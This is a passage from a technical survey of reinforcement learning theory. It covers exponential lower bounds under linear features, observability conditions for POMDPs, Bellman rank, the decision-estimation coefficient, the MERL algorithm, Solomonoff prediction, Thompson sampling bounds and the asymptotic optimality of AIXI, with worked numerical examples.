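Suppose the agent can see the state, but there are too many states to visit. It then needs to generalise from the states it has visited to those it has not. A common approach describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and predicts the value of the action as a weighted sum:

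Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The features φ are known, so only the d weights θ have to be learned. One might therefore expect the learning time to depend on d and not on the number of states.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can fail when the predictions are good but not perfect. Its example is a binary tree in which each action leads to a new branch and only one final state gives a reward. The agent knows the entire tree except which final state gives the reward. Without features, it must try about half of the final states on average.

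Each state now gets a random feature vector of length 1. In enough dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so weighting one state's features by another's and adding them up gives a number close to zero. If the weights at the last level equal the features of the rewarding state, the formula gives a value of 1 for that state and nearly 0 for all others. The same construction works at every level of the tree, so the features describe the values to within a small error δ. But they contain no information about where the reward is, since they could all have been drawn before anyone chose its location.

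The features need only on the order of H/δ² dimensions. For a tree of depth 50 and an error of 0.1, about 55,000 features are enough for the bound of Du and colleagues to reach the order of 2⁵⁰ episodes. The result holds only because the features are allowed some error, since representing every possible location of the reward exactly would require one dimension for each final state. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that when an MDP is fully deterministic and its optimal values are exactly linear, an agent can learn in a polynomial number of episodes.

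Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that planning can require exponentially many samples even when the optimal action-value function is exactly linear, if rewards are noisy and there are enough actions. In their MDPs, the same unknown action is optimal in every state. Its advantage is at least 1/4 at the first step but shrinks by a constant factor at each later step, until noise hides it at the last. An agent must either find this action by chance among exponentially many or detect a tiny difference in average reward. The bound holds even if the agent has a simulator.

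Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, remove the tiny differences by making the best action in each state beat the second best by a constant amount. An agent with a simulator can then learn from polynomially many samples, because a moderately accurate estimate of the values identifies the best action. An agent without one must play every episode from the beginning, and in their MDP each step that reveals nothing about the best action ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least 1/2. In an episode of fifty steps, such an agent reaches the informative last step with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

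The four lower bounds need different assumptions. In the table, c stands for an unspecified positive constant.

| Result | What is linear in the features | What else the example uses | What the agent has | Order of the episodes or queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, values | Values of all policies, with an error δ of at least order √(H/d) | Two actions, no randomness | Full knowledge of the transitions | min(S, 2ᴴ, e^(dδ²/16)) |
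| Du and colleagues, policies | The rule for choosing the best action, exactly and with a margin | Two actions, no randomness | Full knowledge of the transitions | min(2ᴴ, 2ᵈ) |
| Weisz and colleagues | Optimal values, exactly | Exponentially many actions, noisy final rewards, tiny final gaps | A simulator | min(e^(cd), 2ᴴ) |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimal values, exactly and with a constant gap | Exponentially many actions, random transitions | Ordinary play only | 2^(c·min(d, H)) |

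An exponential bound can still be small when d is moderate. At the setting that gives the 2ᴴ in the table, the construction of Weisz and colleagues has e^((d−1)/128) actions, and the bound is a fraction of that. With 1,000 features there are only about 2,450 actions, so the bound is not a practical obstacle, but with 5,000 features there are about 9 × 10¹⁶.

Demonstrations can remove the difficulty for policies. Du and colleagues note that an agent needs only a polynomial number of examples to imitate an expert whose choices are linear in the features. The expert supplies the information that the agent would otherwise have to find by exhaustive search.

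### Observations that reveal the state

The hidden lock is hard because its good and bad states look identical. Suppose that after each press a lamp glows with probability 0.55 if the lock is on track and 0.45 if it has jammed. One reading gives the agent very little information, but it can repeat the same presses in many episodes and average the readings. If the agent knows these probabilities and that the lock is deterministic, about 1,700 episodes per position are enough to find the whole code with 99% probability. With fifty positions and two buttons, the total is 85,000 episodes, compared with 5.6 × 10¹⁴ without the lamp.

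Liu and colleagues make this idea general with a condition they call "weakly revealing". Let O be the matrix whose columns list the probabilities of each observation in each hidden state. The condition is that for some α > 0,

‖Ox‖ ≥ α‖x‖ for every vector x,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. In words, two different mixtures of hidden states must produce measurably different observations. The lock without a lamp has α = 0, and the lamp raises α to 0.1. If the difference between the lamp's two probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the agent would need 10,000 times as many episodes, or about 850 million. A positive α alone therefore doesn't guarantee a short wait.

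*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) gave the first algorithm that explores efficiently under partial observability. "Undercomplete" means there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Liu and colleagues also cover POMDPs with more states than observations, if the next few observations together reveal the state. Their algorithm keeps every POMDP that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, chooses the one whose optimal policy has the highest expected reward, and plays that policy. It then adds the new data and repeats. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in all relevant parameters, but its computation time is not.

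If the hidden states produce different enough observations, planning in a known POMDP takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly as n raised to a power of log n. Liu and colleagues credit this result to Golowich and others. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the approach from planning to learning.

A stronger condition is that each observation can occur in only one state. A camera image may show a robot exactly where it is, for example, although the robot doesn't know in advance which images belong to which place. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for a slightly broader case, in which the optimal values depend only on the current observation and the action. The agent must also have a list of N candidate value functions that includes the true one, and transitions must be deterministic. With at most M hidden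 states at each step, the number of episodes is of order

MA²H⁶ ln N/ε³,

up to further logarithms, however many different observations there are. For M = 2, A = 2, H = 50, N = 2⁵⁰ and ε = 0.1, this comes to 4 × 10¹⁵ without constants. The exponential expression Aᴴ/ε² for the hidden lock is only 26 times larger. At H = 100, the two figures are 6 × 10¹⁷ and 10³², so the polynomial bound is then a great improvement, though still far too large to be useful.

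### Bellman rank and linear transitions

In 2017, Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced a broader condition called low Bellman rank. Under a correct value function, the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. An incorrect value function violates this equation somewhere, and the size of the violation is its Bellman error.

The Bellman rank at a given step is the rank of a table with a row for every policy that could bring the agent to that step and a column for every candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error over the situations that the policy reaches. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be computed by adding and scaling. If it is low, a few well-chosen policies are enough to expose nearly every wrong candidate.

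In an MDP with S visible states, the Bellman rank is at most S, because the average error depends on the policy only through the S probabilities of being in each state. In the hidden lock, each sequence of presses tests a different set of candidates, so the rank is exponential in H. The rank is therefore low only when different ways of acting lead to overlapping evidence. According to Du and colleagues, this holds for MDPs with few hidden states behind rich observations and for many systems with linear structure. The agent also needs a set of candidates that contains the right one. Jiang's algorithm is not computationally efficient.

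Linear MDPs are the best understood of these cases. Their transition probabilities are linear in the known features, so the expected value of the next state is also linear in the features, whatever the value function. An agent that works backwards from the end of the episode can therefore fit a linear formula at every step, even when its current estimates are wrong. The lower bounds of Weisz and Wang and their colleagues don't apply, because the examples used to prove them guarantee linearity only for the optimal values.

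Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) report in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the best worst-case regret over K episodes is of order d√(H³K), which the algorithm LSVI-UCB++ achieves up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and H = 20, reducing the average loss per step to ε = 0.01 takes d²H/ε², or about 2 billion, episodes, ignoring constants and lower-order terms. For the control panel with thirty switches and ten actions, the corresponding expression SAH/ε² gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

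Zhang and colleagues also prove that the same algorithm has an expected regret of order

d²H³/gap + d⁶H⁵,

up to logarithms, where the gap is the smallest loss from any suboptimal action. No algorithm can do better than order dH³ ln K/gap in general, so the leading term is within a factor of about d of the best possible. But in the example, with a gap of 0.1, the first term is 8 × 10⁸ and the second 3 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee therefore puts an average loss of 0.01 per step at about 10¹⁹ episodes, billions of times later than the worst-case rate does.

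The transitions must be very close to linear. Du and colleagues show that learning can still take exponentially long even when each transition probability is linear to within an error of order √(H/d), because small errors in many individual probabilities can add up. The bounds remain polynomial if the total error over all next states is small.

### One measure of difficulty for a whole class

Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin proposed a more general measure in 2021, the decision-estimation coefficient. It compares how much reward the agent could be losing with how much it would learn in the process. Suppose the agent's current estimate of the environment is M̂. It picks a policy π at random from a distribution p, and the true environment M may be any member of the class. The coefficient is

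dec(λ) = max over M̂ of min over p of max over M of E[loss of π in M − λ · D²(M, M̂; π)],

where D² is a squared distance (the Hellinger distance) between the data that π would produce in M and in M̂. The number λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for information. For a finite class, there is an algorithm whose regret over K episodes is roughly at most

dec(λ) · K + λ · ln(number of environments).

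For a bandit with A arms, the coefficient is of order A/λ. The best choice of λ gives regret of order √(AK) times the square root of the logarithm.

For the hidden lock, let M̂ be a lock that never opens. Whichever distribution the agent chooses, some code is tried with probability at most 1/Aᴴ. In the environment with that code, the agent loses almost the full reward and sees almost nothing unexpected. The coefficient therefore stays near 1 until λ is comparable to Aᴴ, and the regret bound is uninformative until K is at least that large. Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds based on a local version of the coefficient, so a high value reflects the difficulty of the class, not just a weakness of one algorithm.

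The coefficient is low only if the agent can always choose policies under which any environment where it would lose much reward also produces noticeably different data. The lamp, low Bellman rank and linear transitions share this property. The coefficient alone does not establish whether a particular environment has it. Someone must first specify the class, and calculating the coefficient for that class can be a research problem in itself. In 2022, Liu and colleagues still considered it unclear whether general complexity measures of this kind covered their weakly revealing POMDPs.

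### Are real environments like locks?

One objection to all these lower bounds is that real environments are not locks. Liu and colleagues call the hard POMDPs pathological and point out that practical systems have learned poker and StarCraft, in which players can't see everything. Du and colleagues say their own examples are not pathological, because almost any choice of features produces such an example. But their argument is about the features of a tree with a single reward, and it does not show that real tasks often resemble such a tree.

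Accepting this reply means giving up a guarantee for all POMDPs, or for all MDPs with linear optimal values. The guarantee would then cover only a smaller class, and "realistic environments" is too vague to specify that class. A minimum α or a maximum Bellman rank would specify it, but an agent may be unable to check such a condition from its own experience. For example, until it finds the code, an agent can't distinguish a lock that opens after fifty correct presses from one that never opens.

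Some real environments also contain locks by design. A password of fifty random bits, checked only as a whole, is the hidden lock with A = 2 and H = 50. But passwords rarely prevent people from living well, because most of what they want isn't behind someone else's password. If a lock protects 1% of the attainable reward, an agent that ignores it loses only 1%. The reply is therefore more convincing as a claim about where the reward is, namely that an agent can get most of it through steps that each give some feedback.

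To support that claim, researchers would have to measure a quantity such as α in environments they chose without knowing whether existing algorithms succeed there, and show that the resulting waiting times are short with all constants included. The small benchmark games in BRIDGE come closest to such a test, but they are weak evidence about large environments with hidden states. Success at poker or StarCraft shows that those games are learnable with the methods used, but it doesn't provide a value of α for predicting the waiting time in a new environment.

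## A finite list of arbitrary environments

The polynomial bounds above depend on some structure in the environment, such as visible states that recur or observations that reveal a hidden state. An agent can do without such structure if it knows that the true environment is one of N candidates and has a complete description of each. It can then compute how each candidate would behave after any history, and that behavior may depend on the whole history in any way. One candidate could be an ordinary MDP, another a hidden combination lock, and a third a game whose rules change at step 5,000.

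Lattimore and colleagues solve this problem with an algorithm called MERL ("Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning"). With high probability, MERL is ε-optimal on all but a number of steps of order

N/(ε²(1−γ)³),

up to logarithms, where values run from 0 to 1/(1−γ). The number of states and observations doesn't matter. But the bound is proportional to N, and lists grow quickly: twenty yes-or-no questions about the environment already give about a million candidates.

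### Testing candidates by their predicted returns

Algorithms for MDPs, such as UCRL2, rely on counts of past transitions. Such counts are useless here because each history occurs at most once, so the agent can try only one action after it.

However, the agent can check each candidate's prediction of the discounted reward it will collect over the next d steps under a given policy. For the true environment, the difference between the predicted and actual reward is zero on average, whatever the history. The agent can therefore add up these differences across otherwise unrelated situations.

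MERL starts with all N candidates and repeats these steps:

1. It considers every policy that is optimal for some surviving candidate, and computes its expected discounted reward over the next d steps under each survivor. It then finds the policy and the two candidates, "high" and "low", for which the two predictions differ most. The difference is Δ.
2. If Δ is more than ε/4, it follows that policy for d steps and records the discounted reward R.
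3. It adds (1−γ)(high prediction − R) to a running total for the high candidate, and (1−γ)(R − low prediction) to one for the low candidate. It discards a candidate whose total over n such trials reaches √(2n ln(n/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of the permitted failure probability δ.
4. If Δ is at most ε/4, it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first candidate still on the list, then returns to step 1.

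The length of a trial is d = ln(8/((1−γ)ε))/(1−γ), long enough that later rewards are worth at most ε/8.

As long as the true environment is on the list, its prediction lies between the high and the low one, so at least one of the two candidates is wrong by Δ/2 or more, and its total tends to rise. The true environment's total does not tend to rise, so it is unlikely ever to reach the threshold. The agent cannot tell which of the two candidates predicted wrongly in a given trial, and a wrong candidate may take part in many trials in which its prediction happens to be right. This makes the proof harder and adds a squared logarithm to the bound.

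When MERL exploits, each policy has nearly the same value in all the surviving environments. Let μ be the true environment and ν the first survivor. The best policy for μ is worth at most ε/4 less in ν than in μ. The best policy for ν is worth at least as much in ν as the best policy for μ is, and at most ε/4 less in μ than in ν. MERL therefore loses at most ε/2 by following the best policy for ν, plus at most ε/8 for rewards after the next d steps.

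A step can still count as bad when MERL is exploiting, because value depends on what the agent will do later. If MERL is likely to begin a trial that loses reward soon, its value is already below the optimum. Lattimore and colleagues separately bound the number of these steps, which make up the larger part of the total.

Some bad steps may come very late, because MERL resumes its trials if two candidates agree for a billion steps and then differ.

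### Twenty bits in numbers

Take candidates that 20 bits can describe, so N = 2²⁰ or about 1.05 million, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 10. Values run from 0 to 100, so the agent may lose a tenth of the maximum. Then

N/(ε²(1−γ)³) ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁰.

At one microsecond per step, this takes just under three hours. Each additional bit doubles the time, so 40 bits take about 350 years and 60 bits about 365 million years.

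The constants in the theorem make the bound much larger. With δ = 0.1, a trial lasts 438 steps, and the guarantee allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ bad steps, or 1.9 million years. Of the extra factor of 5.7 billion, a numerical constant contributes a factor of 65,536 and the squared logarithm a factor of about 2,800. The rest comes from the length of a trial and the steps before trials.

Part of this comes from the test itself. A candidate whose prediction is wrong by ε/8 in every trial gains only 0.0125 per trial on average, and needs about 530,000 trials to reach the threshold. MERL also updates only two candidates after each trial, so it would not discard half the list at once even if one observation contradicted that half.

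Computation is also an obstacle. Lattimore and colleagues note that finding the optimal values takes time exponential in the horizon, even if each probability is quick to compute. With two actions, there are about 10¹³² action sequences of length 438.

### A list that is hard for every algorithm

No algorithm can improve on the factor N for every list. Lattimore and colleagues give a hard list of N small MDPs, each with the same four states and N actions. In the good state the agent receives the highest reward at every step, and in the bad state the lowest. The agent stays in either state for about 1/(1−γ) steps, then returns to a waiting state. From there it moves to a choice state, where its action determines the probabilities of entering the good or the bad state next. One special action is slightly more likely to lead to the good state, and every other action is equally likely to lead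 to either. The special action is different in each of the N environments.

The bound N/(ε²(1−γ)³) is the product of three factors. Being in the good state is worth about 1/(1−γ) more than being in the bad one, so an advantage of ε in value corresponds to a difference of about ε(1−γ) in probability. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/(ε(1−γ))² attempts, as for bandit arms, and the agent must do this for most of the N actions. The third factor, 1/(1−γ), comes from the waiting state. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* that although the agent's actions there don't matter, its policy is already worse than optimal if it will choose badly on leaving. Each future mistake therefore counts for about 1/(1−γ) steps. In the example, the product is about a million actions times 100 attempts times 100 steps. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so this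 is again only an order of magnitude.

*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) uses a similar construction for MDPs with a finite horizon. It compares one base MDP with variants that each differ from it at a single state-action pair. The rest of the argument is the same as for bandits.

Two buttons are enough to create the same difficulty as a million. A lock with a hidden code of 20 presses, each on one of two buttons, has about a million possible codes, and each code acts as a single action. The problem is hard because each experiment tests only one candidate.

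### Infinite lists

Lattimore and colleagues extend MERL to infinite classes by grouping similar environments. They define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value for any policy after any history:

distance(ν₁, ν₂) = sup over h and π of |V(π, ν₁, h) − V(π, ν₂, h)|.

Suppose N balls of radius ε cover the class, so every environment lies within ε of the centre of some ball. The modified algorithm keeps totals for balls instead of single environments. After each trial, it adds to each ball's total the smallest discrepancy of any environment in the ball, and it discards the ball if the total grows too large. The earlier bound then holds with N as the number of balls, except that the agent is only 2ε-optimal. A compact class always has such a finite cover.

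The cover can be enormous. An MDP with 20 states and 10 actions has 3,800 free transition probabilities, so even if two values for each were enough, the cover would contain 2³⁸⁰⁰ balls, or about 10¹¹⁴⁴. An algorithm such as UCRL2 avoids this problem because each transition it observes is evidence against a large part of the class. Lattimore and colleagues leave open whether some variant of MERL could match such specialised algorithms.

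A class without a finite cover may have no bound. As before, let γ = 0.99 and ε = 10. Button A always gives a reward of 0.3, and button B gives none. In environment k, pressing B fifty times in a row opens a door if the last press comes at step k or later, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The class also includes an environment where the door never opens.

If the door never opens, a run of fifty presses loses about 11.9 in value, so every attempt includes at least one bad step. An agent with a finite sample-complexity bound must therefore stop trying after some number of attempts. Consider a deterministic agent that makes its last attempt before step k. In environment k, it sees what it would see if the door never opened, so it keeps pressing A. From step k onwards, trying the door would be worth 60.5 and pressing A is worth 30, so every later step is bad. Whenever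 the agent stops trying, the class contains an environment where this happens. The environments in this class are far apart even when k is large, because the distance includes every history, however late. The class of all computable environments contains this class, so it has no uniform bound either.

Compactness is sufficient for a bound but not necessary. If button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B leads to any of infinitely many complicated games, there may be no finite cover, yet an agent that always presses A is optimal in every one of these environments.

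### Why prediction is so much cheaper

A passive predictor with the same list pays only for the logarithm of N. Suppose that each candidate gives probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, and that the predictor cannot influence the sequence. It gives each candidate ν a prior weight w_ν and predicts with the Bayesian mixture

ξ(x) = sum over ν of w_ν · ν(x).

The mixture gives every sequence x at least w_μ times the probability that the true environment μ gives it. As *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains, the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over all future steps, is therefore at most ln(1/w_μ). This total bounds the expected sum of squared errors.

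With 2^20 (about a million) equally weighted candidates, ln(1/w_μ) is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. This bounds the expected sum of squared errors over both symbols. The two errors at each step are equal in size, so the expected sum for the probability of a 1 is at most 6.9 over an infinite run. On average, the predicted probability can then be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than 693 steps. Doubling the number of candidates adds one bit to the description, which raises this limit by about 35 steps but doubles MERL's.

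Ray Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for a mixture over all computable environments. In the form given by *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the total expected squared error is at most

K(μ) ln 2 + O(1),

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and the last term is a constant that doesn't depend on μ. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity.

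A predictor learns so quickly because each symbol tests all the candidates at once. If the candidates are deterministic, it can follow the weighted majority of those that remain. Each mistake then removes at least half the remaining weight, so a predictor with a million equally weighted candidates makes at most 20 mistakes. An acting agent, however, sees only the result of the action it took, so it cannot distinguish candidates that differ only about actions it never tries.

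An agent can predict almost perfectly and still earn no reward. For example, an agent might try a lock's million possible codes in turn, predicting each time that the lock will stay shut. Its only wrong prediction is on the attempt that opens the lock. The prediction bound applies to this agent too, but it covers only the consequences of the codes the agent enters, and the reward depends on a code it hasn't yet tried. By contrast, an observer who watches someone else open the lock learns the whole code from 20 presses.

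The logarithmic bound requires an exact mixture, which real predictors only approximate. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) show that if a predictor's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits in total, its total squared error can grow by an amount of order η/w_μ, which is η · 2^K(μ) for the universal mixture.

Their proof uses an opening sequence that is certain in one environment but has a small probability q under the mixture. The altered predictor treats the next η/q symbols after this opening as fair coin flips. Because the opening is rare under the mixture, this adds at most η to the predictor's average log loss. With q = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.001, it spoils 1,048 predictions in the environment where the opening always occurs, adding 524 to the squared error there. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra error is only of order η.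 Prediction errors can therefore also be exponentially large, but this happens in rare environments and results from imperfect learning.

### When a logarithm is enough for an agent

An agent can also identify the true environment in a number of experiments proportional to log N, if the experiments are informative enough. Suppose the million candidates correspond to 20 switches, each live or dead, and the agent can test each switch separately. Twenty tests are enough because each one halves the remaining list, which gains one bit. An attempt at a hidden lock with a million codes yields only about 0.00002 bits on average, so gaining 20 bits takes on the order of a million attempts.

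Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, turn this comparison into a regret bound. Thompson sampling is the posterior sampling described earlier, applied here to a choice among actions that don't change the environment. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio

Γₜ = (expected regret at step t)² / (expected information gained at step t about which action is best).

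*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) interprets it roughly as the cost per bit of information about the best action. If Γₜ never exceeds Γ, the regret at step t is at most the square root of Γ times the information gained. The total information cannot exceed the entropy H(A\*) of the prior belief about the best action A\*, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. Adding up the steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

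E[R(T)] ≤ √(Γ · H(A\*) · T),

where the expectation also averages over environments drawn from the prior.

The entropy, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), is at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions. The ratio Γ depends on how much one action reveals about the others. The table shows the bound for 2²⁰ actions that are equally likely to be best, which gives an entropy of 13.9 nats.

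| What the agent sees after each action | Upper limit on Γ | Steps until the average loss is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards of all actions | 1/2 | 69,000 |
| Its own reward, with mean rewards linear in 20 known features | 10 | 1.4 million |
| Its own reward, with no known relation between actions | 524,288 | 73 billion |

Only the last row grows in proportion to the number of actions. The hard list of Lattimore and colleagues falls in that row, so the entropic bound doesn't contradict theirs. The uncertainty enters as log N, but a second factor of order N multiplies it.

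Prior knowledge helps by lowering the entropy. With ten unrelated arms that are equally likely to be best, the bound on average loss falls to 0.01 after 115,000 pulls. If the agent is 99% sure of one arm and considers the other nine equally likely, this takes only about 3,900 pulls. MERL does not benefit from prior knowledge in this way because it treats all candidates alike.

This faster learning holds only on average over the prior. Expected regret is never negative, so if its average is R, the regret in an environment with prior weight w is at most R/w. With a million equally weighted candidates, the regret in one of them could be up to a million times the average. A small bound on the regret in every environment is therefore a much stronger guarantee than the same bound on the average.

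An agent may not need to identify the environment exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) observes that when actions are correlated, learning a "blurry" version of the truth is enough for low regret and takes far less information. Covers play a similar role in MERL, but the entropic bound contains the logarithm of their size. In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues replace the true environment with one from a discrete set of surrogates. For episodes of length H, they obtain regret of order H√(dT), up to logarithms, where d measures how quickly the logarithm of the cover's size grows as its balls shrink.

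### Entropic bounds for decision processes

In a decision process, actions also affect later states, so an information-ratio argument must account for delayed consequences. Vanessa Kosoy derived a regret bound of this kind for deterministic MDPs. According to her summary in *dimensional regret without resets*, the bound depends on the entropy of the prior and on a quantity called the prediction dimension, D.

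The prediction dimension is the largest number of different state-action pairs whose outcomes can be revealed one at a time so that, before each is revealed, two candidates that fit all the earlier outcomes still disagree about it. It is less than N and never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. For a hidden lock, with each complete code treated as one action, it is N − 1, because each failure rules out only one code. The bound then depends on roughly N log N, which again agrees with the lower bound.

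It can be far smaller when simple rules govern a large environment. One example is a ring of 100 cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends on its current state, its two neighbours and which of two buttons the agent presses. There are 2¹⁰⁰ states, but the same local rule, a table with 16 entries, applies to every cell. If the agent can see all the cells and knows the rewards, both the prediction dimension and the entropy in bits are at most 16. The agent can learn each entry separately, from any cell where the corresponding pattern appears.

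Kosoy's bound assumes that the environment has no traps. If the process restarts regularly, the average discounted loss, as a share of the maximum value, falls like √(1−γ) as the horizon lengthens. Reducing this loss to 0.01 takes an effective horizon of order 10,000 steps, before multiplying by the entropy, the dimension and the length of an episode. Without restarts, the loss falls only like the cube root of 1−γ, so the 10,000 becomes a million.

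Kosoy's attempts to extend the result to random environments gave still weaker rates, so she changed the method and proved a bound for random MDPs without restarts in which the loss falls like √(1−γ), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound requires a stronger condition against traps and no longer improves as the prior becomes more certain. It depends instead on other dimensions of the class, one of which can be as large as N(N−1)/2 for a list of N environments. She did not know whether that limit could be lowered to something proportional to N.

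## All computable environments

MERL needs a finite list of candidates, or at least a finite cover. The largest class that theorists usually study has neither. It contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, including random ones if the program has a source of random numbers. Lattimore and Hutter choose this class because of the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a machine can compute anything people would intuitively call computable. If the laws of physics are also computable, the real world belongs to the class.

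The class is countable, so its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No agent can have a single bound on its number of bad steps that holds for every environment in the class, so researchers ask for optimality in the limit instead. Whether an agent can achieve this depends on the version of optimality, how the agent discounts future rewards, and whether it can act at random.

### AIXI and the end of exploration

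AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayesian agent for this class. It gives each environment ν a prior weight, typically 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it combines the environments into a mixture ξ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. No computer can run AIXI, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. A program can do this for a version of AIXI that comes within ε of the best value.

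Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau disproved this for every fixed prior in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A family of environments from Leike and colleagues illustrates how this happens. In ν_∞, pressing button β gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while pressing button α twice leaves the agent with no reward for three steps. ν_k is identical until step k, but from step k on, pressing α twice leads to a better path. Suppose a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 gives ν_∞ a prior probability of 1/2 and each ν_k a prior probability of 2^(−k−1). If the agent presses α twice at step s and finds no better path, it rules out every ν_k with k ≤ s, and the remaining ν_k together have a posterior probability of 1/(2^s + 1).

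Another attempt lowers the agent's value by about 0.015 if the better path is closed and raises it by at most 0.5 if the path is open, so it isn't worthwhile once the probability of success is below about 0.029. After a failed attempt at step 6 or later, the agent never tries again, and it misses the better path in every ν_k with a larger k. Waiting doesn't help, because all the remaining environments give the same rewards as long as the agent presses β. A more even prior only delays the last attempt. If ν_k has a weight of 1/(2k(k+1)), the agent makes no further attempt after a failure at step 33 or later. The weights of infinitely many environments must have a finite sum, so the share that remains after each failure shrinks to zero under any prior.

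### Priors that dictate behaviour

A badly chosen prior can prevent exploration from the start. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take an arbitrary computable policy π and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. They define an environment ρ that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

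ξ′ = ½ρ + (ε/2)ξ.

The mixture of ρ and ξ still gives every computable environment a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ρ and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the posterior weight of ρ stays at 1/(1+ε). A deviation from π is worth 0 in ρ and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value under the mixture is at most ε/(1+ε). Whenever the agent expects more than ε from following π, its only optimal action is the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects 2% of the maximum reward from following π will not deviate.

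Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a prior under which AIXI's initial value is within ε of π's value in every environment. Leike extends the construction to classes that do not contain the mixture by pairing each environment with a copy that penalizes deviation from π.

Prediction is much less sensitive to the prior. K(ν) depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters it by at most a constant, so the number of prediction errors also changes by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because AIXI may avoid the actions that would provide evidence against a bad prior.

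Orseau's result also covers natural priors, so no choice of prior makes AIXI asymptotically optimal. The failure therefore does not depend on using a prior like this one, which is arguably contrived because it puts most of its weight on a single punishing world.

### What no agent can achieve

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also contains a theorem about agents of any design, Bayesian or not. The theorem covers deterministic policies in deterministic computable environments and assumes computable discount weights. Its proofs use two buttons, "up" and "down".

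No such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Let μ be an environment in which up always pays 1/2 and down pays 0. Call a series of down presses a long run if it carries just over a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began. For γ = 0.99, a long run has 29 presses. If a policy π begins a long run at step t, its value in μ at that step is at most

(1 − 1/4) · 1/2 = 3/8,

which is 1/8 below the optimum. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step T, π never completes another long run.

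Now let ν be identical to μ until the agent completes a long run that began at step T or later. The last press of that run and every later press of down give reward 1. In ν, the policy π receives the same observations and rewards as in μ, so its value is at most 1/2. An agent that pressed only down from step t ≥ T would lose at most a quarter of the discount weight before receiving reward 1 at every step, so its value would be at least 3/4. The value of π is therefore at least 1/4 below optimal at every step after T. Because T is fixed and a program can compute the length of a long run, ν is computable, so π fails in an environment that belongs to the class.

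No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. If a program computes π, then another program computes the environment

μ(h, a) = 1 if a ≠ π(h), and 0 if a = π(h),

where h is the history and a is the agent's action. The policy π earns nothing at any step, although a reward of 1 is always available, so its average gap is 1. This environment is only slightly more complex than the policy it defeats. Lattimore and Hutter consider it a problem mainly if the world is adversarial, for instance if it contains another learning agent. Each agent could then gain by becoming more complex than the other, without limit.

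They left open whether a computable agent with a random number generator could escape this argument. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, state that a simple modification of the argument rules out strong optimality for such agents too. For example, the environment can estimate the probability that the agent will press each button to within 0.01, and give a reward of 1 for the button with the lower estimate. The agent then receives at most 0.51 per step on average, when it could receive 1.

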